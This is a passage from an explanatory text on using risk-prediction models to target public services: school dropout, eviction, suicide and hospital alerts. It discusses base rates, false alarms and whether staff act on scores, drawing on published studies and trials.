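The model with all the data found a group at somewhat higher risk. But even by that model's estimates, nobody in the other group had more than an 85% chance of graduating, so there was room to raise every student's chance by 5 percentage points, or even 12. Each group contained about 4,400 students, so a 5-point gain would produce about 220 extra graduates in either. Adding the individual data raised the AUC by about 0.08, which would be an impressive improvement on a benchmark, but it would not increase the number of graduates.

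School data worked so well because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income and race. Most students within a school had similar predicted chances of graduating. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, and their graduation rates were close to 70%, about the same as for students with red labels. The small rural districts that make up most of the state, where teachers know students personally, used the system less.

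The argument is weakest in assuming that everyone with room to improve gains the same number of points. If the service instead removed an eighth of each student's risk of not graduating, it would produce about 215 extra graduates in the group chosen with all the data and 176 in the group chosen by school, so individual scores would be worth having. But Perdomo and colleagues think the students chosen by school may respond better, since their attendance and test scores are closer to what they need to graduate. Nobody in the study received help on the basis of school data, so its results can't show which is right.

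Targeting by school misses struggling students in successful schools. According to the fuller model, about 10% of the test students had less than a 90% chance of graduating but were not in the group chosen by school. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff are more likely to have time for them. School data are also cheaper to collect, and using them avoids labelling individual students as high risk. They can also direct help that can only be given to a whole school, such as smaller classes. García Mathewson suggests in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that flagging entire schools might steer state spending towards them.

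The researchers think the result may hold in similar Midwestern states, such as Minnesota or Illinois, but caution against assuming it applies to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

### Paying for accuracy or for places

An organisation can spend a programme's budget on better predictions or on helping more people. Suppose 200 of a college's 1,000 students will fail a course without tutoring, and tutoring helps one in five of those it reaches to pass. The college can tutor 100 students.

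| Option | Students tutored | Of whom would otherwise fail | Failures averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Current model | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Better model | 100 | 60 | 12 |
| Current model, 50 more places | 150 | 70 | 14 |
| Perfect model | 100 | 100 | 20 |

Adding 50 places averts more failures than the better model, even though the extra students are lower down the list and only 20 of them would have failed. The better model averts two additional failures, as many as 25 extra places would, so the college should buy it if it costs less than those 25 places. The example favours the more accurate model by assuming that tutoring works equally well on everyone who would otherwise fail.

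Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out the trade-off in general. In his model, the benefit of an intervention varies between people along a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The planner can serve a share α of the population, and has predictions of each person's benefit whose correlation with the real benefit is γ. If the planner serves the people with the highest predictions, and α is below one half, the average gain across the whole population is

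V = αμ + γσφ(z)

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share α above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. A lottery would achieve αμ, and prediction adds the rest.

Expanding capacity raises V at a rate of μ + γσz, and improving the correlation raises it at a rate of σφ(z), which is roughly σαz when α is small. Dividing one by the other gives the prediction-access ratio. If μ is small compared with σ, this is about

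γ/α

and a larger μ makes it higher still. The scarcer the places, the more an extra place is worth relative to accuracy, because better predictions can only improve the choice of the few people served.

For example, if the predictions explain 9% of the variation in benefit (γ = 0.3) and the programme serves 2% of the population, the ratio is about 15, so serving another 1% of the population is worth roughly 15 times as much as raising γ by 0.01. But that expansion makes the programme 50% larger, which could easily cost more than 15 times as much as the improvement in prediction, so the ratio is useful only alongside the costs of both. Perdomo also limits the result to interventions that help most people, since much of the value of prediction for a risky medical procedure lies in identifying those it would harm.

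Some agencies care more about finding the people in most need than about the average benefit. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, measure success by the share of those people that a programme reaches. In their model, small improvements in accuracy are worth most when predictions are barely better than chance or when the system is already nearly perfect. In between, where most real systems operate, a small increase in capacity usually reaches more of the people in need than an equal increase in the share of variation the predictions explain.

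A model tested on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers explained 15% of the variation in how long they were out of work, which is typical for social predictions. About 15% of their spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. An office that used the model to screen a tenth of jobseekers would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed, and one that screened a quarter would reach 56%. To reach three quarters, it would have to screen about 40%. A decision tree simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper did almost as well as the full model, reducing the share reached by 1% to 8%.

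This fits Wisconsin, where school data had already provided the initial gains from prediction. More precise estimates of treatment effects may also add little. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) reports that extremely coarse estimates can still lead to nearly optimal allocations.

But there are exceptions, which can depend on how a planner values the outcome. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cash-transfer programme in Ethiopia that gives $100 to each household it selects and spends $13 on each household it surveys. The programme starts by surveying 20% of households and paying 5%. If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, that balance is about right, and both shares should grow together as the budget grows. If the planner values a dollar more when it goes to a poorer household,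 the programme should pay fewer households and survey more.

### Inequality between areas

School data worked in Wisconsin because students at risk were concentrated in certain schools. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) turns this into a general model. In it, a planner can either pay for predictions about individuals and help the worst off, or use freely available averages to find the worst-off units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, and help the people in them.

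In the simplest case, help costs c per person and improves each person's welfare by δ, except that people who are already doing well gain less. Let ρ be the average share of such people in a unit, and let g measure how much this share varies between units, from 0 for no variation upwards. With a budget B, when helping everyone would cost C, choosing the worst-off units and helping everybody in them achieves at least

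B × (δ/c) × [1 − ρ + gρ(1 − B/C)]

The term 1 − ρ is what the planner would get by choosing units at random. The rest of the bracket is the additional gain from choosing the worst-off units. This gain grows with inequality and shrinks as the budget approaches the cost of helping everyone.

Suppose 30% of people are already doing well, the budget covers a quarter of the population, and individual predictions are perfect but use a fifth of the budget. Targeting individuals then achieves 80% of what it would if predictions were free. Targeting units instead guarantees 88% if inequality is high (g = 0.8), but only about 75% if it is low (g = 0.2).

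Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with American school districts, using household income as a stand-in for welfare. Choosing whole districts worked better in greater Los Angeles and New York state, where districts differed greatly from one another, and targeting individual students worked better in Utah, where districts were more alike. These comparisons assume that predictions cost a fifth of the budget and that schools can avoid giving places to their best-off 30% of students without a score. The assumed cost matters because a state that already holds the records it needs can probably produce scores for much less, and if perfect predictions were free, choosing whole districts could never do better than targeting individuals.

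In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali et al. (2025) use a later model to show that a planner who waits to collect more observations can predict individuals more accurately but become less able to improve welfare. They find that inequality drives this effect.

### Eviction in St. Louis

Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, found that targeting individuals had substantial value in St. Louis, Missouri, even though the area's segregation makes it seem like choosing neighbourhoods should work there. About 30% of people in the city and the surrounding county live in a neighbourhood that is more than 90% White or more than 90% Black, according to *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024).

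One study compared two policies for sending outreach workers door to door to tell tenants where to find help. The first sends workers to every rental property in the neighbourhoods with the most recent evictions. The second sends them only to properties that a model rates as high-risk, about 8.5% of the total. Visiting fewer properties in each neighbourhood means more travel, so the researchers gave both policies the same budget and counted travel against it. They then counted how many properties with eviction filings between November 2022 and January 2023 each policy would have reached.

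Individual targeting reached considerably more in almost every case. The exception was in the county, when the budget was small, travel between neighbourhoods cost 50 times as much as travel within them, and workers had to visit the riskiest properties first. To estimate evictions averted, Mashiat and colleagues assumed that a visit would cut a property's risk by 30%, 50% or 70%. With a 30% cut and a budget large enough to visit every property in three county neighbourhoods, individual targeting would avert 67 evictions, compared with 12 for neighbourhood targeting. The researchers did not measure whether visits prevent evictions, so the ratio between these numbers is more informative than the numbers themselves.

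Mashiat and colleagues give two reasons why their result differs from that of Shirali and colleagues. First, outreach workers who cover a whole neighbourhood cannot skip the tenants who are doing well, whereas a school can skip its strongest students. Second, the properties at high risk of eviction are scattered across many neighbourhoods, even though St. Louis is among the most segregated cities in the United States.

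Eviction is also much rarer than failing to graduate from a struggling school. In the county, 24.7% of high-risk properties had an eviction during the three months, compared with 0.5% of the others. Most visits in a neighbourhood-wide campaign could therefore achieve almost nothing, however effective the advice. In Wisconsin, 32% of the students chosen by school did not graduate on time, compared with 39% of those chosen with all the data, so under either method a place had a reasonable chance of going to someone who needed it.

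## Rare outcomes and false alarms

In St. Louis, about one in four of the properties rated high-risk had an eviction filing within three months, so outreach workers who visited them would often have found a tenant in trouble. Suicide is far rarer, and when an outcome is that rare, nearly everyone flagged by even an excellent model would have avoided it without help.

### Positive predictive value

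The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who would in fact have the bad outcome. It depends on the base rate p, which is the share of the whole population who will have the outcome. It also depends on the model's sensitivity s, the share of those people whom it flags, and its specificity c, the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Among N people, the model flags N × p × s who will have the outcome and N × (1 − p) × (1 − c) who will not. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives

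PPV = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Suppose 100 people in a population of 1 million will have the outcome, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 80 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 80 out of 10,079, or about 0.8%.

The flag is still informative, since a flagged person's risk is nearly 80 times the average. But the average is 1 in 10,000, so even a flagged person's risk is less than 1%.

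| Change | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Outcome 10 times as common | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Outcome 100 times as common | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |

Even if the model caught every case, the share of its flags that are correct would barely improve, because the false flags come from the much larger group who were never in danger. For half of its flags to be right, the model would need a specificity of about 99.992%. The AUC doesn't reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common the outcome is. Anyone who screens a large population for something rare has the same problem, including AI companies that scan their users' conversations for signs of danger.

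### When a flag is worth acting on

Whether a PPV of 0.8% is too low depends on what happens to the people flagged. Suppose that intervening costs k per flagged person, counting money, time and distress. It prevents a share e of the bad outcomes that flagged people would otherwise have had, and each of those outcomes does harm L. Acting on the flags does more good than harm if PPV × e × L is greater than k, so the break-even condition is

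PPV = k / (e × L)

A grave outcome or an effective intervention lowers the PPV that is needed, and a costly or harmful intervention raises it.

If the intervention is a phone call that costs $20 and prevents one case in ten, calling all 10,079 people costs about $200,000 and prevents 8 cases, or about $25,000 per case prevented. That is good value if the cases are deaths and staff keep making the calls even though almost every alert is false.

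If the intervention is a week's detention in hospital and it prevents half the cases, it prevents 40, with about 250 people detained for each one. That is nearly five years of confinement per case prevented, almost all of it served by people who would not have had the outcome. Someone who counts only total welfare might accept this to prevent a death, but it is hard to justify to a person whose odds of avoiding the outcome without detention were 125 to 1. The calculation also leaves out people who avoid asking for help because they fear being detained.

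If a person is only just willing to act on a PPV of 0.8%, the reasoning behind the net benefit measure's weights implies that they consider a missed case about 125 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The PPV is an average over everyone flagged, so a programme can pass this test as a whole even if many people near the threshold would fail it individually. To get the most out of the programme, the organisation should flag only people whose risk is at least k / (e × L).

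### How well models predict suicide

In Alex Pokorny's 1983 prospective study of suicide prediction in psychiatric patients, 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives, and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) argue in *Pokorny's complaint* that all later prospective studies have had similar results, and that mental health services should therefore try to give every patient an adequate standard of care.

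Machine learning models that predict suicide still produce mostly false alarms. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the cohort studies, models identified 45% of suicides with a specificity of 95%. The PPV was 6%, assuming that 0.7% of people would die by suicide within a year. A model with about this accuracy would have a PPV for suicide of 17% among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, but only 0.1% in the general population.

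Some studies report much higher PPVs because they recruit nearly as many people with the outcome as without it. Spittal and colleagues list a model for children in emergency departments that had a PPV of 90% in a sample in which 47% had self-harmed. At the cohort studies' average of 2.1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 18%.

The outcome is also rarer when the prediction covers a shorter period. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025) describes a model used to flag the 5% of patients at highest risk. The PPV was 1.6% for suicide within 180 days of leaving hospital, but only 0.2% for suicide within a week.

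*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues), a second review from 2025, is more favourable. It examined 167 models and 29 tests of models on new data. The median C-index in those tests was 0.81; the C-index is a version of the AUC that can allow for how long each person was followed. This score is similar to that of models used elsewhere in medicine, and the reviewers conclude that "blanket criticisms" of suicide prediction are not based on evidence.

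However, researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new data, and only nine of the 29 tests checked calibration. The review identifies five models with good discrimination and calibration. But two of them overestimated the risk of suicide by a factor of two to four among the 0.5% of cases with the highest scores, the ones an intensive programme would start with.

The Oxford Suicide Assessment Tool for Self-harm (OxSATS) is a carefully built model that estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm from 11 factors, including age, sex, recent medication and the method of self-harm. Fazel, Vazquez-Montes and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, developed it using Swedish records of 37,523 people who had received emergency or specialist care after harming themselves. In a test on 15,649 people from other parts of Sweden, its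 C-index was 0.77.

The researchers had planned to call anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5% "higher risk", but hardly anyone's risk was that high, so they preferred a cut-off of 1%. For suicide within six months, this gave a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 71%. For suicide within a year, the figures were 82% and 54%. These figures and the number of suicides imply the following approximate results.

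| OxSATS with a 1% cut-off, 15,649 people | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 108 | 178 |
| People flagged | 4,580 | 7,260 |
| Suicides among people flagged | 73 | 146 |
| Suicides among people not flagged | 35 | 32 |
| PPV | 1.6% | 2.0% |

About 98% of the flags are false alarms at either horizon. Fazel and colleagues say that a high score should therefore not have harmful consequences, and that hospitals should not decide whom to admit based on the score alone. They recommend giving clinicians the probability instead of a high-risk or low-risk label.

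### Can a low predictive value be good enough?

The two 2025 reviews disagree more about how accurate the models need to be than about how accurate they are. Spittal and colleagues argue that if clinics used these models to allocate intensive services, most would go to people who may not need them, and more than half of the people who later died by suicide would be classified as low risk. They want every patient treated for self-harm to get a needs assessment, treatment for risk factors that can be changed, and effective aftercare.

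Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that a PPV means little until one knows what the flag leads to. A low one may be acceptable if the intervention is harmless and has other benefits, such as preventing self-harm or accidental deaths. (Fazel helped to develop OxSATS and one of the five models that the favourable review recommends, and is also an author of that review.)

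The reply about false alarms seems right. If a hospital offers a service to everyone, the share of recipients who would otherwise have died is the base rate, which is lower than the PPV of any useful model. In the Swedish test, 0.7% of all patients died by suicide within six months, compared with 1.6% of those flagged. If a hospital can afford therapy for only 29% of its patients, choosing them with OxSATS would reach 68% of those who would otherwise die, compared with 29% if they were chosen by lottery. The objection about missed cases is stronger, especially where a service is cheap enough to offer to everyone.

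In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) estimated how accurate suicide risk prediction must be for two interventions to be cost-effective in the United States. They defined cost-effective as costing at most $150,000 per additional year of healthy life.

| Intervention | Cost per patient | Reduction in suicide attempts | Break-even PPV for attempts | Break-even PPV for deaths |
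|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Several existing models were accurate enough to pass. The reductions came from pooled trials, but Ross and colleagues assumed they were proportionally the same at every level of risk. If the patients at highest risk respond less than others, the PPV has to be higher.

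An intervention can be cost-effective without greatly reducing suicides. In the simulation, a model with a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95% flagged roughly one patient in twenty. Follow-up calls to those patients reduced suicide deaths from 15.3 to 14.8 per 100,000 people a year. Therapy reduced them to 13.7, but at that specificity, it would have needed a sensitivity of about 36% to be cost-effective.

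### The prevention paradox

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the classic account of why helping only the people at highest risk can fail to prevent most cases. A large number of people at low risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Rose contrasted a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects the most susceptible people, with a population strategy, which tries to lower everyone's risk.

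Rose used "prevention paradox" to mean that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part (*Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, 2026). Researchers now also use the term for a slightly different situation, in which most cases come from people at low or moderate risk.

For example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system, uses a model called REACH VET to score its patients' suicide risk every month and treats the top 1% as high-risk. Levis, Dimambro and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high-suicide-risk*, looked up the scores of 4,810 VA patients in the month before they died by suicide in 2017 or 2018. Only 452 (9.4%) were in the top 1%.

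| Risk tier | Share of patients | Share of suicides | Risk relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 9.4% | 9.4 |
| Moderate | 23% | 44.7% | 1.9 |
| Low | 76% | 45.9% | 0.6 |

The model does find people at much higher risk. But if a programme halved the suicide rate in the top tier, which would be a remarkable success, it would prevent only 4.7% of all the suicides. Lowering every patient's risk by 5% would prevent slightly more. With about 2,400 suicides a year, halving the top tier's rate would prevent about 113, and a fall of that size between one year and the next could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who looked only at the total might conclude that the programme had failed. (Researchers have linked the real programme to fewer suicide attempts, though not to fewer suicides.)

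Lowering the threshold catches more of the patients who will die by suicide, but each flagged patient is less likely to be one of them. Levis and colleagues quote the developers of REACH VET as saying that the top 5% of patients by predicted risk account for 24% of suicides over a year. The VA would have to help five times as many people to reach about two and a half times as many of those who would otherwise die. OxSATS misses only 18% of suicides within a year, but it flags nearly half of the patients.

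The people outside the VA's top tier also differ from those in it. Among the patients who died, the top tier had included 13% of those aged 18 to 34 but under 2% of those aged 75 or over, and 10% of White patients but 6% of Black patients. Lower-risk patients used fewer mental health services and had more missing data, so the model had less information about them. Some may have been at high risk all along, in which case a better model would help. Others were probably at low risk, and no threshold would flag them without also flagging a great many similar people.

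*A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics* finds that a small reduction in risk across a large population prevents more suicides than reducing risk among people with mental illness. In practice, this holds only if lowering risk among healthy people is at least as feasible as lowering it among people with mental illness.

A health system can take a middle course between treating the top 1% and trying to change a whole country by offering a brief intervention to everyone in a group already known to be at higher risk. *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* describes a World Health Organization trial that randomised 1,867 people in five countries to usual treatment or to a short education session with follow-up contact. Over 18 months, significantly fewer people died in the group that received the session and follow-up.

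## When warnings do not change what staff do

In the readmissions example, a nurse reached 60% of the patients the hospital flagged. That share can be much lower when an organisation gives scores to busy staff and leaves them to decide what to do.

### The PRISM trial in Wales

PRISM (predictive risk stratification model) estimates each patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. It uses 37 variables, mostly from hospital and general practice records, and sorts each practice's patients into four groups: the 0.5% at highest risk, the next 4.5%, the next 15% and the remaining 80%. Its AUC was 0.749, similar to other models of this kind, but it underestimated the risk for the highest-risk patients.

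*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) tested PRISM, a risk prediction tool, in a stepped-wedge trial with 230,099 patients. The researchers invited all 77 general practices in one part of south Wales, and 32 volunteered. The practices got PRISM at different times over the following year, along with two hours of training, a handbook and support from two local general practitioners (GPs). The trainers suggested home visits, early appointments and team reviews for patients at risk, but each practice decided how to use the scores.

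Practices hardly used the PRISM software. In the 32 practices, 58 staff registered and logged in a total of 260 times, or about eight times per practice. Logins understate its use somewhat, because most practices printed a list of patients and worked from that. Even so, patients used more health services once their practice had PRISM.

| Per patient per year | Without PRISM | With PRISM | Adjusted difference |
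|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.005 |
| Outpatient visits | 1.70 | 1.72 | +0.035 |
| Cost to the health service | £1,535 | £1,548 | +£76 |

Snooks and colleagues report that emergency admissions rose by 1%. This matches the change on the logarithmic scale they used to stop a few patients with many admissions from dominating the results. But admissions rose by 5 per 1,000 people, from a base of about 160, which is closer to 3%. The software cost only 11p per patient in the first year, so almost all of the £76 was for extra care.

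There was little sign that the extra care helped patients. Death rates did not change. Patients who returned a questionnaire reported better physical health with PRISM, but their overall quality of life was no better and they were slightly less satisfied with their care. The physical health result is hard to trust, because in the same survey patients at the highest risk of admission scored as healthier than those at the lowest.

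### Why admissions might have risen

The trial's result is harder to interpret because it coincided with a payment scheme. The Welsh government was paying practices to list the 5% of their patients at greatest risk of an emergency admission, review a tenth of that list, and hold at least four meetings a year about those patients. Practices in the trial were paid throughout but had to do this work only once they had PRISM. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the duty to review patients. Practices that chose patients for review in some other way might have had the same rise in admissions, and practices with PRISM but no payment might have ignored it.

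Interviews with staff at 18 of the practices suggest that the payment was the main reason anyone used PRISM. One GP called it "a useful tool to achieve points". Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021) found in *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* that most practices applied PRISM to fewer than 0.5% of their patients over a few weeks. By the end of the study, only two practices were still using it after submitting their paperwork.

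A short burst of reviews could still have raised admissions. One GP described inviting patients in to write care plans and then admitting some because they looked unwell. Evans and colleagues suggest that GPs may have become more cautious about patients they now knew to be at high risk, and that the extra attention may have made patients more worried about their health. GPs may also have had less time for everyone else.

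The numbers fit the last explanation better than the others. Five extra admissions per 1,000 people comes to about 1,150 a year across all the patients in the trial. The highest-risk group had only 1,129 people, so if reviewing them had caused the whole increase, they would have averaged about one more admission each per year. But their adjusted number of admissions fell slightly, although it rose on the logarithmic scale. Most of the absolute increase was in the group between the 80th and 95th percentiles of risk, whom few practices reviewed. Patients in the two lower-risk groups also accounted for most of the extra cost.

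Either the reviews took time away from other patients, or something else changed during those months and the statistical adjustment did not fully account for it. With so many patients, even a small bias could produce a statistically significant result. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that PRISM did not reduce admissions than that it increased them.

England's health service committed more money to a similar idea, with £480 million over 2014–2017 for general practices to find and manage patients at high risk of unplanned admission. More than 95% of practices took part, most of them using risk scores, but the planned national evaluation never happened.

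### Staff who keep to their own judgement

Welsh GPs had to look at the scores to be paid, but Swiss employment caseworkers had no such incentive when researchers gave them a system that recommended programmes for jobseekers, such as language courses, computer training or subsidised work. The system used benefit-based targeting, predicting each jobseeker's months of stable employment over the next year after each type of programme, or after waiting. In one example, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job-search course, so the job-search course was expected to lead to four fewer months of work than no programme.

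Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, randomised caseworkers within 21 employment offices, giving 146 access to predictions for their own clients and leaving a control group of 137 without access. They also calculated recommendations for the control group's clients, but showed them to no one, to measure how often caseworkers made the recommended choice without seeing it.

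| Programme chosen within 90 days | Caseworkers with access | Caseworkers without access |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the top recommendation | 12% | 12% |
| Was among the statistically best options | 29% | 29% |

Caseworkers with access to the predictions never opened them for 63% of their jobseekers, and 15% of these caseworkers never opened any. Behncke and colleagues found that reading a prediction had no consistent effect on which programmes caseworkers chose, and no clear effect on employment. They estimated these effects by comparing the two randomised groups and allowing for the share of predictions that caseworkers opened, which avoids comparing keen caseworkers with reluctant ones.

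The low match rates show that caseworkers did not already agree with the system. Behncke and colleagues think that caseworkers either trusted their own experience more or feared that a successful pilot would lead to binding recommendations. Some may also have had a different aim. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation, and only 25% named a rapid return to work, which the law emphasises. In Canada, similar resistance helped end a recommendation system before any office had tried it.

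Kentucky's unemployment programme ranked people by risk and required its offices to follow the ranking, so staff could not ignore it. The Swiss system used a better kind of prediction than a risk ranking, but it did not change what staff did.

Judges also usually make the final decision. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial, according to Liu and colleagues. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider such scores. Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and crime before trial also rose.

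Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that showing the judge a risk score in the Dane County trial had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Far fewer people in New Jersey were in jail awaiting trial after the state adopted scores in 2017, but Liu and colleagues warn that the effect of such scores is difficult to separate from that of the wider reforms that often accompany them.

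### Alerts with no next step

A warning can also reach staff who are willing to act but do not know what to do. Some Welsh GPs said they had almost nothing to offer the patients on their lists. The health board had planned to give practices more access to community care teams, but did not do so.

Hospital alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are a clearer case. The condition often causes no symptoms, so doctors miss it. These alerts detect an injury from blood tests instead of predicting one, but the doctor who receives them faces the same problem. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. For half of them, a message appeared whenever a clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It linked to a menu of low-risk tests but gave no advice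 specific to the patient.

Clinicians noticed the alerts. They recorded the kidney injury for 70% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63% in the usual-care group, and ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests. But within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury, compared with 20.9% of the usual-care group (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

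The overall result combined very different outcomes at non-teaching and teaching hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group. At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly less common with alerts, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals but decided to group them by teaching status only after seeing the data, and they describe the finding as a hypothesis for further research. There is still some reason to doubt that the gap was due to chance. The death rate in the usual-care group matched the rate at the same two hospitals before the trial, so an unusually healthy comparison group does not explain the gap. The researchers checked whether extra fluids, other medicines or the type of clinician who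 saw the alert could explain it, and found no evidence that they did. They suggest that alerts may have distracted staff from more important work or pushed them to do something unnecessary. They had run the trial without asking patients for consent because they and the hospitals' ethics boards assumed that an alert could do little harm.

The same research group then tested an alert with a specific next step. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, enrolled 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking at least one of three types of medicine that may harm the kidneys. The alert prompted doctors to stop the medicine. Within a day, doctors stopped at least one such medicine for 61.1% of the alert group and 55.9% of the usual-care group. In the alert group, 23.1% of patients died, had dialysis or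 had a worsening injury, compared with 25.3% in the usual-care group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The alert changed the treatment of about 5 patients in 100. If stopping the medicine explained the whole 2-percentage-point difference in outcomes, it would have prevented a bad outcome in about two of every five patients whose treatment changed. That effect is implausibly large, so if the difference is real, the alert probably also worked in other ways. The alert could change treatment least for anti-inflammatory painkillers, because doctors already stopped them for 79% of patients without it, as guidelines recommend.

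Other trials have given staff more help along with the warning, with disappointing results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a set of recommended treatments in 2,208 patients. Staff gave more treatment, but patients did no better.

In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning score to send a kidney specialist to patients before any injury appeared in their blood tests. The specialist examined the patient, wrote recommendations and spoke to the ward team within six hours. Among 180 patients, those who had the early visit did no better than those who had usual care. Ward teams were also less likely to follow this advice than specialists' advice in usual care, perhaps because in usual care they had asked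 for it. With so few patients, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

The overall evidence on kidney alerts is a little more favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with fewer kidney injuries getting worse, but not with fewer deaths.

### Alert fatigue

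Staff who receive too many alerts may start to ignore even the important ones, which is called alert fatigue. Making a system more sensitive can therefore reduce the number of patients it helps. Suppose a ward gets 20 alerts a day, 4 of them correct, and nurses act on 80% of alerts. They respond to about 3.2 real cases a day. The hospital then lowers the alert threshold, and the ward gets 60 alerts a day, 6 of them correct. If nurses now act on only 40% of alerts, they respond to about 2.4 real cases a day, 25% fewer than before, even though the system detects 50% more.

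The best-known example of too many alerts is the first sepsis model from the American electronic records company Epic, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7% involved sepsis. The model produced alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, so only about one flagged patient in eight had the condition. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of sepsis cases, and the model caught 33%, less than twice as many.

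The study measured the model's accuracy, not how staff responded or whether patients survived, so it does not show that alert fatigue occurred, though staff would have had good reason to lose patience with the model. The model is also not an example of accurate predictions failing to help, since its AUC was only 0.63. The researchers attributed Epic's better reported results to its use of billing codes to define sepsis (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

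Epic's second model is much more accurate but still produces many false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of patients with sepsis before onset, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The number is high partly because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can set off many alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

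Direct evidence of fatigue is harder to find than evidence of false alarms. In the first kidney trial, the number of other alerts that staff received did not explain the extra deaths. In the second, the alert worked about as well for clinicians who had seen it many times as for those who had seen it few times, and its effect did not clearly fade over time. These were secondary analyses of one kind of alert, so staff may still tire of alerts that are less often correct.

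### When staff are right to override a score

A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert is usually right, because most such alerts are false. How much harm dismissals do depends on whether staff can tell which alerts are real. Suppose a hospital flags 100 patients, of whom 20 will develop sepsis, and staff dismiss 60 of the alerts. If they dismiss alerts at random, they will miss about 12 of the 20 cases. If they have useful information that the model does not use, they might miss only 3, while sparing 57 patients an unnecessary response. Dismissing an alert does no harm if staff are already treating the patient.

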